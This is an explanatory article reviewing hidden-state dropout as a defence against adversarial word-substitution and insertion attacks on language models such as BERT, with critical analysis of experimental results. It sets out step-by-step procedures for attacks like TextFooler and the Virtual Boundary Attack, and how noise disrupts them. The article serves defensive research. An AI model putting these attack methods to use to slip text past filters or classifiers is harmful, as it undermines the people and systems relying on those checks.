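# Hidden-state dropout as a defence against adversarial attacks on language models

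## What are hidden states, dropout and adversarial attacks on text?

Hidden-state dropout adds noise to a neural network by setting randomly chosen parts of its internal representations to zero. Engineers have long used dropout in training to keep a network from fitting quirks of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Some researchers have also proposed it as a defence against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a spammer might swap three words in an email to get it past a filter.

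Most of the direct evidence on this defence in language models comes from experiments between 2022 and 2024 on BERT, GPT-2 and T5. These models date from 2018 and 2019 and are small by the standards of 2026, so the results are limited evidence about current systems.

### From a sentence to a label

Suppose a BERT model that labels film reviews as positive or negative is given the sentence "The film was a delight." BERT is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are mostly whole words, though rare words break into several pieces. This sentence makes eight tokens, counting the full stop and the two markers that the software adds at the start and end. Each token then gets an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that is the same wherever the token occurs.

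The tokens' numbers then pass through the layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens and uses the weights to mix information from the whole sentence into each token's numbers. A small network then transforms each token's numbers separately. After one layer, the numbers for "delight" depend on "film" and "was". A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it at that layer.

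The hidden states at each layer form a matrix with one row per token and one column per dimension, or unit. The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 units, so the example sentence produces an 8-by-768 matrix, or 6,144 numbers, at each layer. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (Shen, Pu and colleagues, 2023), the main study of dropout at answering time, used the larger version, which has 24 layers and 1,024 units.

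The last step is to turn the hidden states into an answer. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) showed in *BERT* that one additional output layer is enough to adapt the model to a wide range of tasks. For the film review, that layer produces scores for "positive" and "negative", which a standard formula converts into probabilities. The higher of the two is the model's confidence in its answer.

Researchers use the word "decoder" for two different things. In entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in a text, the model labels every token. Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023), in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*, call BERT the encoder in such a system and the labelling layer on top of it the decoder. That decoder can be tiny, and its only input is the hidden states.

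T5's decoder is a large network in its own right. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, treats every language task as turning one text into another, so the model needs a part that writes. Its decoder generates the output token by token while drawing on the encoder's hidden states. "Dropout in the decoder" therefore means noise in a labelling layer in one paper and noise in a text generator in another. (GPT-2 has only the text-generating half. To make it a classifier, Shen and colleagues put a classification layer on top.)

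### How dropout works

Let *h* be one number in a hidden state and *p* the dropout rate. Dropout replaces *h* with

*h′* = *h* × *m* / (1 − *p*)

where *m* is 0 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise. The division by 1 − *p* makes up for the units that vanish. A unit survives with probability 1 − *p* and grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*) when it does, so its expected value is still *h*.

Suppose a hidden state has four units, (3, −1.5, 0.6, 6), and the dropout rate is 25%. Dropout randomly sets some units to 0 and multiplies the rest by 4/3. If it drops only the second unit, the result is (4, 0, 0.8, 8). If it drops the first and last, the result is (0, −2, 0.8, 0). The last unit is 8 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 6, its original value.

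Dropout leaves a unit's average value unchanged, but the value in any single run can be far from that average. The standard deviation is the unit's size times √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At a dropout rate *p* of 10%, a common setting for BERT, that is a third of the unit's size. Some variants instead drop whole rows of the matrix, which removes a token's entire vector.

In training-time dropout, the ordinary use, the network learns with a fresh random draw at each step, and the engineer switches dropout off before the model is used. Because of the rescaling, nothing else has to change at that point, and the same sentence always gets the same answer. Test-time dropout stays on while the model answers. Shen and colleagues ran it at the training rate of 10%, which would zero about 614 of the 6,144 numbers in the example's matrix at each layer where it applies. The same sentence can then get a different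 confidence score, and sometimes a different label, each time someone submits it. Neither use changes the model's parameters during the forward calculation, whereas weight perturbation does.

### How a word-substitution attack works

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can shift every pixel by an invisible amount. Words do not allow this, since there is nothing 1% of the way from "film" to "movie". Attacks on text therefore search through whole replacements. The standard example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed for an attacker who knows nothing about a model's insides but can submit text and read off the confidence scores. On the example review, with invented scores, it goes like this:

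1. **Rank the words.** The model is 96% confident that the review is positive. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how much confidence the model loses. Without "delight" the score falls to 58%, a loss of 38 points. Without "film" it falls by 2. "Delight" goes to the top of the list, and common function words such as "the" drop out of it.
2. **Collect synonyms.** For "delight", TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest words in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms. It discards any that are a different part of speech, and any that move the whole sentence too far from its starting point on an automatic similarity score.
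3. **Try them.** Each surviving candidate goes into the sentence, and the sentence goes to the model. If any candidate flips the label, TextFooler picks the flipping candidate with the highest similarity score and stops.
4. **Otherwise, keep going.** If nothing flips the label, TextFooler keeps the candidate that lowered the confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

Jin and colleagues give an example of a negative film review that complains of "impossibly contrived situations". Changing that phrase to "impossibly engineered circumstances", and "totally" to "fully", reversed the label that an older type of network gave the review.

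BERT did little better. On long film reviews from IMDB, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% after TextFooler changed about 6% of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries per review. The ranking step matters a great deal. When Jin and colleagues changed the same number of words at random on a news-topic task, BERT still got 80.8% right, against 12.5% with ranking. The attack depends on small differences in the model's scores, so a defence could try to blur those differences.

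Three other attacks recur in the dropout experiments or in the arguments about them:

- TextBugger, from Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, mixes word swaps with deliberate typos, so that "foolish" may become "silly", "folish", "fo0lish" or "f oolish", whichever hurts the score most.
- PWWS, from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and orders the swaps by combining each word's importance with the damage its best substitute does.
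- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, ranks words by masking them one at a time, then uses a second copy of BERT, given the unmasked sentence, to propose substitutes that fit the context.

Entity recognition needs its own attacks because swapping a word can change which names a sentence contains. Instead of swapping words, Yang and colleagues insert the first or last word of a name elsewhere in the sentence.

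### Keeping score

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defences on four measures, and most of the literature uses some or all of them. In a hypothetical test of 100 sentences, the model labels 90 correctly before any attack. The attacker targets only those 90, using 18,000 queries in total. The attack flips 63 labels and fails on the other 27.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Better for the defender |
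|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90 of 100 | 90% | Higher |
| Attack success rate | 63 of 90 | 70% | Lower |
| Accuracy under attack | 27 of 100 | 27% | Higher |
| Number of queries | 18,000 ÷ 90 | 200 | Higher |

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack have different denominators, which are easy to mix up. In a small experiment in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025), a BERT model got 48 of 100 sentences right, and TextFooler flipped 45 of those 48. That gives a success rate of 93.75%, but dividing by all 100 sentences would have given 45%. Accuracy under attack was 3%, down from 48%, which was already roughly the level of a coin toss.

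Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare, because researchers set different rules for the attacker. Li, Xu and colleagues limited both the share of words the attacker could change and the number of queries. With those limits, an undefended BERT kept 19.1% accuracy against TextFooler on news topics, compared with the 12.5% that Jin and colleagues had measured. Shen and colleagues' attacks stopped only once the model gave the wrong label with more than 60% confidence. It is safer to compare defended and undefended models within the same study.

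### What the attacker can reach

How well a random defence works depends on what the attacker has access to, and Shen and colleagues separate three positions.

In a **query attack**, the attacker submits a text to the target model itself, reads the scores and edits the text. If the target uses dropout at test time, those scores are noisy. The attack counts as a success as soon as the target gets an altered text wrong.

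In a **dynamic transfer attack**, the attacker cannot develop the attack on the target itself but has a copy of it that includes the same random defence. The attacker builds a text that fools the copy, then sends it to the target, which processes it with a new random draw.

In a **static transfer attack**, the attacker develops the text on a copy of the target that has the same parameters but no randomness. This makes the scores repeatable, but the attacker doesn't test the text against the target's noise before sending it.

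Both transfer settings assume that the attacker has an exact copy of the target's parameters, which few attackers have for a commercial model. Their baseline can also mislead. An undefended target is identical to the static copy, so every text that fools the copy also fools the target, and Shen and colleagues list a 100% attack success rate against it. Any randomness in the target will lower that rate. Transfer between different models is much weaker. When Jin and colleagues gave an older kind of network IMDB reviews that had been altered to fool BERT, it still labelled 85.1% of them correctly.

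### Do the substitutions keep the meaning?

All these figures depend on the assumption that the altered text keeps the original meaning. If a swap turns a positive review into gibberish, a wrong label is poor evidence that the model is weak.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, think this assumption mostly fails. They paid crowd workers to rate from 1 to 7 whether individual swaps preserved meaning, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". When workers could see the surrounding words, only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5, compared with 13% for PWWS and 7% for BERT-Attack. A typical attack makes several swaps, and they count it as valid only if every swap passes, so the probabilities multiply. At 24% per swap, a two-word attack has about a 6% chance of being valid and a three-word attack about 1%.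 Across the four attacks they studied, they estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

They also found that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not with the original, so the meaning can drift a little at every step. Fixing this cut its success rate against BERT on news topics from 85% to 25%, and stricter similarity limits brought it down to 7.5%. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, had already seen success rates fall by more than 70 percentage points after tightening the rules on meaning and grammar.

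For PWWS, the cause is fairly clear. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked 26,600 of its swaps and found that only 20.2% used a synonym in the right sense. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which fits when "recommend" means "advise" but not in "I highly recommend it".

Still, the 96% figure probably overstates the problem for a classifier, which only has to get the label right. A positive review can change in meaning and still be positive. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of original reviews and 71.9% of attacked ones. They correctly labelled 85.9% of reviews attacked by TextFooler, not significantly different from the originals, compared with 74.8% for PWWS and 71.1% for BERT-Attack. So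 when TextFooler flips the predicted sentiment, the model has usually made a real mistake, even if the sentence now reads strangely. This is less certain for PWWS and BERT-Attack.

Newer work has not settled how noticeable such swaps are. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on AI peer review, found that readers had trouble spotting synonym swaps in papers even when they knew to look for them. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) tested an attack that replaces and deletes words. Human judges decided that 7% of the altered texts kept their original meaning, 63% had a different meaning and 30% were nonsense.

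Attackers can also use a language model to rewrite text instead of swapping in synonyms. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared the two methods and found that the rewrites read more naturally and succeeded more often. Shen and colleagues tested dropout against TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS, so their results don't establish how well it would work against an attacker who rewrites whole sentences.

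## Why might dropping hidden units make a model harder to fool?

Researchers have offered two largely independent explanations. Training-time dropout may push a model to spread its decision over many hidden units, so that no single unit matters much. Test-time dropout makes the model's scores noisy, so an attacker has trouble telling which changes are working.

### What dropout does to a linear score

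Take the simplest possible output layer. It multiplies each hidden unit *h*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the products to get a score, *s* = Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. A high score means "positive". Under dropout, the score becomes

*s′* = Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / (1 − *p*)

where each *m*ᵢ is a separate 0-or-1 draw. Dropout leaves each unit's average unchanged, so the average of *s′* is still *s*. The variance of *m*ᵢ is *p*(1 − *p*), and dividing by (1 − *p*)² leaves *p*/(1 − *p*). The draws are independent, so the variances of the terms add up:

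Var(*s′*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × Σ *w*ᵢ²*h*ᵢ²

This variance raises the average training loss, even though the average score stays the same, because the usual loss function curves upward. A score that comes out too low raises the loss more than an equally large overshoot lowers it. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) showed that the extra loss is roughly half the variance times the curvature of the loss. Training with dropout therefore penalises Σ *w*ᵢ²*h*ᵢ². Because the terms are squared, one contribution of 4 adds 16 to the sum, while four contributions of 1 add 4.

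For example, suppose all four hidden units equal 1 and *p* is 50%. One model has weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1, 1). Both score 4 without dropout. With dropout, the first model scores 0 half the time and 8 the other half, while the second scores 0 only one time in 16 on average.

| | Weights (4, 0, 0, 0) | Weights (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score without dropout | 4 | 4 |
| Variance under dropout | 16 | 4 |
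| Loss of score if the first unit is erased | 4 | 1 |
| Worst loss from a shift of Euclidean length *e* | 4*e* | 2*e* |
| Worst loss from shifting every unit by *e* | 4*e* | 4*e* |

The last two rows describe different attackers. The first is limited to a shift of total length *e* and does the most harm by moving the units in proportion to their weights, which lowers the score by *e* times √(Σ *w*ᵢ²). The second can move every unit by *e* in the harmful direction, which lowers the score by *e* times the sum of the weights' sizes. That sum is 4 for both models. If the same score were spread over 768 units, losing any one unit would barely change it, but the second attacker would still lower it by 4*e*.

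If the linear argument holds, training-time dropout should help against damage concentrated in a few units but not against many small changes that all push the same way. This counts against the defence, at least for images, because *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributed adversarial examples to near-linear behaviour in high dimensions, where such small changes add up. The paper also reported that dropout did not significantly reduce vulnerability.

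Setting every *h*ᵢ to 1 also leaves out cases where dropout can make the model easier to fool. Dropout evens out the contributions *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, but the effect of a given shift in the hidden state depends only on the weights. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0.1) and the score must be 4. Weights of (4, 0) give a variance of 16. Weights of (2, 20) give two contributions of 2 and a variance of 8, so the dropout penalty favours the second pair. With those weights, however, a shift of length *e* can lower the score by about 20*e*, up from 4*e*.

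Wager and colleagues observed that dropout allows large weights on features that are usually zero but informative when present, such as rare, telling words in a document. In their simulation, a model trained with dropout got 73% of the examples containing such features right, compared with 66% for one trained with a standard penalty on large weights. These large weights improve accuracy on clean inputs, but an attacker can also exploit them.

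Combining many features does not always make a network robust either. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that, in one setting, two-layer networks learn an average of several features even though more robust features exist, and that an attacker can exploit this average.

### Do trained networks behave this way?

The training-time explanation has a formal guarantee behind it, but only against a limited kind of opponent. In *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020) consider an opponent who multiplies each input feature by a random factor that averages 1 and cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). They proved that for a family of models including linear and logistic regression, dropout noise is the most harmful noise this opponent can choose, so training with dropout is the best preparation. The result extends to the last hidden layer of a neural network. But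 the opponent must draw each factor independently of the others and of the data, so the guarantee doesn't cover a real attacker, who looks at the text and picks changes that work together.

Experiments with random deletion fit the theory. *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014) trained a linear classifier with and without dropout, then deleted features at random from the test data. The dropout-trained version did better when more than 10% of the features were deleted, and its advantage was clearest above 50%.

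Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, pointed out that a network can cope with dropout by copying information into just enough units to withstand the dropout rate used in training. They trained small networks on handwritten digits at dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, then removed more and more units. Accuracy on the training data barely fell until the share of units removed reached the training rate. After that, networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated quickly. Networks trained on correct labels held up much better, but about equally well at all three rates, so a higher rate gave little extra protection.

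Language models can still depend heavily on a few units. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found two units in the 768-unit BERT whose removal from every layer cut sentiment accuracy from 92.5% to 71.7% and lowered the score on a sentence-similarity task by 44 points. Removing random pairs of other units changed no task's score by more than about a point. BERT's original training used 10% dropout, so dropout at that rate did not prevent this dependence. One likely reason is that ordinary dropout chooses which units to drop separately for each token and layer, so the same unit is almost never dropped everywhere at once. The dependence is also reversible. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed the pair before adapting BERT to each task, no score fell by more than 3 points. Other language models show a similar dependence. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*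 (2025), zeroing a few such units in the last layer sharply reduced the accuracy of most of the models tested.

In *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) mainly studied test-time dropout against deliberate attacks on image models, but some of their runs used dropout only in training. Against a quick attack that shifts every pixel by the same small amount, 50% training-time dropout cut the attack's success rate on small colour photos from 32.5% to 15.9%, which the linear argument would not have predicted. However, a stronger attack that refines its changes over many steps still succeeded 100% of the time on handwritten digits after training with 30% dropout. Perhaps dropout made the weakness harder to exploit in one step without removing it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*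 (2026) compared network-intrusion detectors with and without 50% training-time dropout and found no significant difference in attack success.

The training-time explanation is therefore sound for missing or randomly damaged units. As an account of protection against a deliberate attacker, it looks weak.

### How noisy scores mislead a query attack

TextFooler's word ranking depends on readings of the model's confidence, and test-time dropout adds noise to each of them.

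Suppose deleting one word truly lowers the confidence by 0.05 more than deleting another, and each reading has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The noise in the difference between the two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042. The true gap of 0.05 is 1.18 times that. A normal variable falls at least 1.18 standard deviations below its average about 12% of the time, so the attacker puts the two words in the wrong order that often.

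For a gap *g* and noise *σ*, the chance is Φ(−*g*/(*σ*√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the ratio of gap to noise matters:

| Gap ÷ noise | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 1.67 (the example) | 12% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

Noise therefore scrambles the order of words with similar importance scores but rarely changes the order of words whose scores are far apart. In the film review from the TextFooler example, "delight" and "film" were 36 points apart in importance. With the same noise, that gap is 12 times the size of the noise, and the attacker would practically never confuse the two words.

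Noise is more likely to mislead the attacker in longer texts, because more unimportant words can outrank an important one by chance. If one word has a true importance of 0.05 and 100 others have none, each of the others has only a 12% chance of outranking it, but the chance that at least one does is about 78%. The attacker can still reach the important word later, but will have wasted queries and perhaps some of the permitted word changes. Noise also interferes with the choice of synonyms. If the attacker tries 50 candidates and keeps the one with the lowest score, that candidate may have scored lowest only because of noise.

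*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on text, using Gaussian noise in the hidden states instead of dropout. It proved that when the noise is small, a word's measured importance is normally distributed around its true importance. In one news item, the noise moved "Yesterday" above "Airlines", which had been the most important word. The average number of queries the TextFooler attack made against BERT on news topics rose from 317 to 701. Ranking the words takes the same number of queries with or without noise, so the extra queries came from a longer search for substitutes.

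### Gradients that keep changing

Some attackers have the model's parameters, so they can compute a gradient instead of deleting words or pixels one at a time. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. Wang and colleagues' explanation of test-time dropout concerns these attackers. Each draw of dropout produces a slightly different network with a different gradient, so a step that helps the attacker against one draw may not help against the next.

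The attacker knew the whole network and both dropout rates, and computed gradients on randomly sampled versions of the network. On handwritten digits, test-time dropout at 50% cut the strong attack's success rate from 100% to 13.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. Even a 10% rate cut the attack's success to 24.7%. On the colour photos, a 70% rate reduced success to 43.3%, with a clean accuracy of 77%. A rival method that also removes units at random, but keeps the large ones more often, reduced it only to 77.8% at about the same clean accuracy.

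To show why, Wang and colleagues plotted sampled gradients for one photo. The gradients spread out more as the dropout rate rose and varied much less under the rival method. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is thin because the plots cover only five of the photo's 3,072 input values, with 50 samples each.

### A theory of noisy features

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) calculates how often noise makes an attacker take a wrong step. The attacker proposes a random change to an image, compares the model's scores before and after, and keeps the change if it seems to help. The defender adds noise to a hidden layer. The attacker takes a wrong step when the noise reverses the sign of the difference between the scores, so that the attacker keeps a change that hurts the attack or discards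 one that helps it.

Let *ν* be the variance of the defender's noise and *μ* the variance of the attacker's proposed changes. Let *G*ₕ and *G*ₓ measure how steeply the attacker's objective responds to the hidden layer and to the input. The key quantity is

*R* = (2*ν*/*μ*) × (*G*ₕ²/*G*ₓ²)

Their theorem states that the chance of a mistake rises with *R*. Under the same assumptions, that chance is arctan(√*R*)/π, which is 10% when *R* is 0.1, 25% when *R* is 1 and 40% when *R* is 10. It can never exceed 50%, the error rate of an attacker who is guessing. So past a certain level, more noise hardly confuses the attacker further, but it can keep reducing clean accuracy.

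The derivation needs several assumptions:

- The noise and the attacker's proposals are both Gaussian.
- The noise is small and does not change the model's average output.
- The model is close to linear over the distances involved.

The predictions held up fairly well on images. In a vision transformer, adding noise at the layer with the steepest response kept accuracy at 77.3% under a random-search attack, compared with 48.3% at the layer with the shallowest response. The link between steepness and accuracy was weaker in an older type of network. The benefit also varied a lot between models. After 10,000 queries, two models had 0% accuracy without a defence, but 69.1% and 22.2% with noise.

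The reasoning above applies to an attacker who takes only one pair of readings for each comparison. But an attacker can recover the signal from a random defence by averaging or by sending more queries, as Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*.

### What carries over to text

The ranking argument carries over best because it assumes only that an attacker compares noisy scores. It also works for dropout as long as many units contribute to the score, since the sum of many small independent effects is close to normal. If two or three very large units dominate, as they can in BERT, the score barely moves in most draws and jumps in a few.

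Nguyen and colleagues' formula is harder to apply because replacing "delight" with "pleasure" is a single jump to a word on a short list, and a linear approximation may be poor over that distance. The general point about the signal-to-noise ratio should still hold, but the exact percentages probably won't. Wang and colleagues' account of changing gradients doesn't apply directly to TextFooler, which never computes a gradient, although it deletes words one at a time as a crude substitute.

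The training-time argument has a different gap, which is that it doesn't predict whether the effect of a word swap stays concentrated inside the model. A single swap is a concentrated change to the input, and the linear model suggests that dropout should help with such changes. But attention passes the effect to every token's hidden state, where it may become many small shifts that all push the same way. Only experiments on text can show which happens.

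The test-time explanation also implies a limit, since noise makes inputs that fool the model harder to find but does not remove them. Nguyen and colleagues assume that noise leaves the model's average output unchanged, so any input that fools the original model still fools the noisy one on average. In a static transfer attack, the attacker searches on a noise-free copy, so the noise does not disrupt the search. The defence then works only if a random draw happens to stop the finished text from fooling the model.

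## Does dropping hidden states in training protect entity recognition?

Yang and colleagues tested the training-time idea most directly. They designed an attack on entity recognition, traced its success to the layer that reads the hidden states, and tried to make that layer more robust by dropping hidden states in training. They concluded that dropout helps a model resist the attack without hurting its normal performance. Their results show a small benefit in English and, at the dropout rates they favour, no clear benefit in Chinese.

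### The Virtual Boundary Attack

Word-swapping attacks are poorly suited to entity recognition. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an existing attack replaced "Sydney" with "soccer" in "Ceremony for the 2000 Sydney Paralympics". The model then stopped reporting a place name, which was correct because the sentence no longer contained one.

The Virtual Boundary Attack keeps a sentence's original words and inserts a boundary word, which is the first or last word of an entity already in the sentence. Yang and colleagues suspected that models rely heavily on these words. They tested this on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by hiding parts of entities and measuring how far the probability of the model's original label fell. In English, hiding a boundary word lowered that probability by nearly 50 percentage points. In Chinese news text, hiding a boundary word lowered it more than five times as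 much as hiding a word from the middle of an entity.

Take the invented sentence "Reporters learned on the bus that Paul Fischer would miss the match." The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker runs the model, which labels "Paul Fischer" as a person.
2. The attacker picks a boundary word, say "Fischer", and a place to insert it. Places inside an entity or within two words of one are off limits, because a stray "Fischer" there could break up the name or form a new one. This two-word margin is the safety distance. The start of the sentence is far enough away, which gives "Fischer reporters learned on the bus that Paul Fischer would miss the match."
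3. The attacker runs the model again and compares the labels, ignoring the inserted word and its neighbours within the safety distance. If any other label has changed, for instance because "Paul Fischer" no longer counts as a person, the attack has succeeded.
4. If nothing has changed, the attacker replaces "Paul Fischer" with mask tokens and runs the model once more. The attack also succeeds if the label on the stray "Fischer" is now different.
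5. If both checks fail, the attacker moves on to another position or boundary word.

Yang and colleagues give a real example of each kind of success. In one, a model stopped recognising "Paul Fischer" after they put "Fischer" at the start of the sentence. In the other, a model labelled an inserted "South" as a place when the sentence contained "South Korea", but stopped doing so when they masked "South Korea".

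The attacker needs only the model's labels, not its confidence scores, and can try many insertions on each sentence. An average English test sentence has 24 tokens and 2.45 entities, which allows up to about 118 insertions before the safety distance excludes some. An average Chinese sentence has 45 tokens and 3.13 entities, which allows up to about 282. If each insertion had an independent 1% chance of working, the attacker would succeed on 69% of the English sentences and 94% of the Chinese ones. The measured success rates against an undefended BERT were 73.2% and 85.5%. The model may well handle nearly every insertion correctly even though the attack succeeds on most sentences, so a defence has to block almost all of the insertions that work.

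The attack also did better than older ones. Against RoBERTa on English text, it succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 17.1% for the attack in *RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021), which swaps entities for unfamiliar ones of the same type and replaces words around them. The 17.1% is surprisingly low, because in Lin and colleagues' own tests on the same collection of English text, RockNER cut the F1 of a RoBERTa-based recogniser from 92.4 to 58.5. (F1, the usual score for entity recognition, combines the share of reported entities that are right with the share of real entities that the model finds.) Yang and colleagues may have run a weaker version of RockNER.

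### Is every success a mistake?

The masking check in step 4 is open to question, because a model that changes its label when the context changes is doing roughly what an entity recogniser should do. A reader who sees a stray "Fischer" in a sentence about Paul Fischer will reasonably take it for his surname. If the sentence didn't mention him, "Fischer" could be a company or a typing error.

The masking check accounts for much of the attack's success in English. With BERT, the attack succeeded on 22.3% of English entities under the check in step 3 and on 55.4% under the masking check. In Chinese the two figures were closer, at 55.4% and 61.8%. Yang and colleagues give only a combined success rate per sentence for the defended models, so a fall in that rate could come from either check.

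Both checks compare the model's output with its own earlier output, not with the correct labels, and the attacker takes the boundary words from the entities the model reports. A model that found no entities would leave the attacker nothing to insert and would get a perfect attack success rate of 0%. A low success rate is therefore a good result only if F1 stays high.

### Does the fault lie in the labelling layer?

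The defence depends on which part of the model the attack fools, so Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether it was the encoder or the decoder, which here is the small labelling layer.

They took the successful attacks on BERT and compared each inserted word's hidden state before and after masking the original entity. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was above 0.93 for the inserted words and averaged 0.95 for the other words. Because the hidden state barely changed but the label still could, they concluded that the encoder was fairly stable and the decoder was not robust to slight changes.

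Two vectors with a similarity of 0.93 can still differ considerably. If they have equal length, the angle between them is about 22 degrees, and the distance between their tips is √(2 × (1 − 0.93)), or 37% of their length. A labelling layer could reasonably respond to a shift of that size.

BERT's few very large units could also hide bigger changes. Suppose two such units made up 90% of a hidden state's squared length and stayed the same. The overall similarity would be 0.93 even if the other 766 units had a similarity of only 0.3. It would help to know how far the hidden states move when an insertion fails to fool the model, but Yang and colleagues measured only successful attacks.

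Even if the shifts are small, the encoder may be partly responsible for the errors. It could be placing these words so close to the border between two labels that any sensible labelling layer would switch labels. The encoder and the labelling layer also learn together during fine-tuning, so dropout between them changes what both learn. A better result with dropout therefore would not show that the labelling layer had been the weak part.

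### What exactly did they drop?

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller standard version of BERT, with a plain labelling layer, on OntoNotes, a large annotated text collection with 18 entity types, including people, organisations, dates and percentages. They ran separate experiments on its English and Chinese parts. During training, they applied dropout with probability *p* to the hidden states at entity boundaries. This defence can only be applied during training because it relies on labels that mark where each entity starts and ends, which aren't available when the model is in use.

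They do not specify whether they zeroed a boundary word's whole vector or separate units within it. The two would work very differently.

If dropout zeroed whole vectors, the labelling layer received only zeros for each dropped word. Because it labels each token from that token's own hidden state, it could learn little from these zeros except how common each label is at a boundary. The encoder would learn nothing from a dropped position, because the training signal has to pass back through the units that dropout switched off. A rate of 80% would therefore discard close to 80% of the boundary labels. The labelling layer would also not learn to cope with slightly altered hidden states, which was the purpose of the defence, because it would receive each boundary word's vector either intact or zeroed.

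If dropout zeroed individual units, the labelling layer was trained on damaged hidden states. But the damage at a dropout rate of 80% is extreme, because only about a fifth of the units remain and the usual rescaling multiplies their values by five.

The undefended baseline probably used dropout too. BERT is normally fine-tuned with 10% dropout, and Yang and colleagues don't mention switching it off. If they left it on, the experiment measures the effect of extra dropout at entity boundaries, not the effect of using dropout at all.

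### A small gain in English, almost none in Chinese

The results, in per cent, include a baseline trained with weight perturbation, which here means small random changes to the model's parameters during training:

| Training | English attack success | English F1 | Chinese attack success | Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added dropout | 73.2 | 89.2 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| Dropout, *p* = 0.3 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 85.1 |
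| Dropout, *p* = 0.5 | 70.8 | 88.7 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| Dropout, *p* = 0.8 | 75.1 | 87.6 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| Weight perturbation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 84.7 |

Yang and colleagues write that attack success "drops significantly" at dropout rates of 0.5 and 0.3 while F1 is almost unaffected. They are right about F1, which falls by at most half a point, but their claim about attack success is much too strong. In English, attack success falls by at most 3 points, to 70% of sentences. In Chinese, it rises by 0.2 points at a rate of 0.3 and falls by 0.8 points at 0.5.

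The largest improvement in the experiment came in Chinese at a dropout rate of 0.8, where attack success fell by 5.1 points and F1 by only 0.7. Yet Yang and colleagues describe the results at 0.8 as poor and blame insufficient training. That description fits English, where this rate made the model easier to attack and lowered F1 by 1.6 points, but not Chinese, where attack success was lower than at either of the other two rates.

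There is no obvious reason why the same dropout rate would hurt in one language and help in the other. Chinese BERT models read text character by character, so an entity boundary is a single character rather than a word, which may change how much the model loses when dropout affects it. The experiment doesn't test that or any other explanation.

They also conclude that dropout beats weight perturbation, but their results clearly support this only for Chinese. In English the two are practically tied, since 70.2% and 70.4% differ by about nine sentences, and at a rate of 0.5, dropout does slightly worse on attack success. Dropout does better in Chinese, mainly because weight perturbation made the model more vulnerable than it was with no defence.

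### How much of this could be chance?

Some of these differences could be due to which sentences happened to be in the test sets. The English test set has 4,561 sentences with at least one entity, and the Chinese one has 2,392. The success rates must be calculated over roughly these numbers of sentences, because only about half of all the test sentences contain an entity and an attack has nothing to insert without one.

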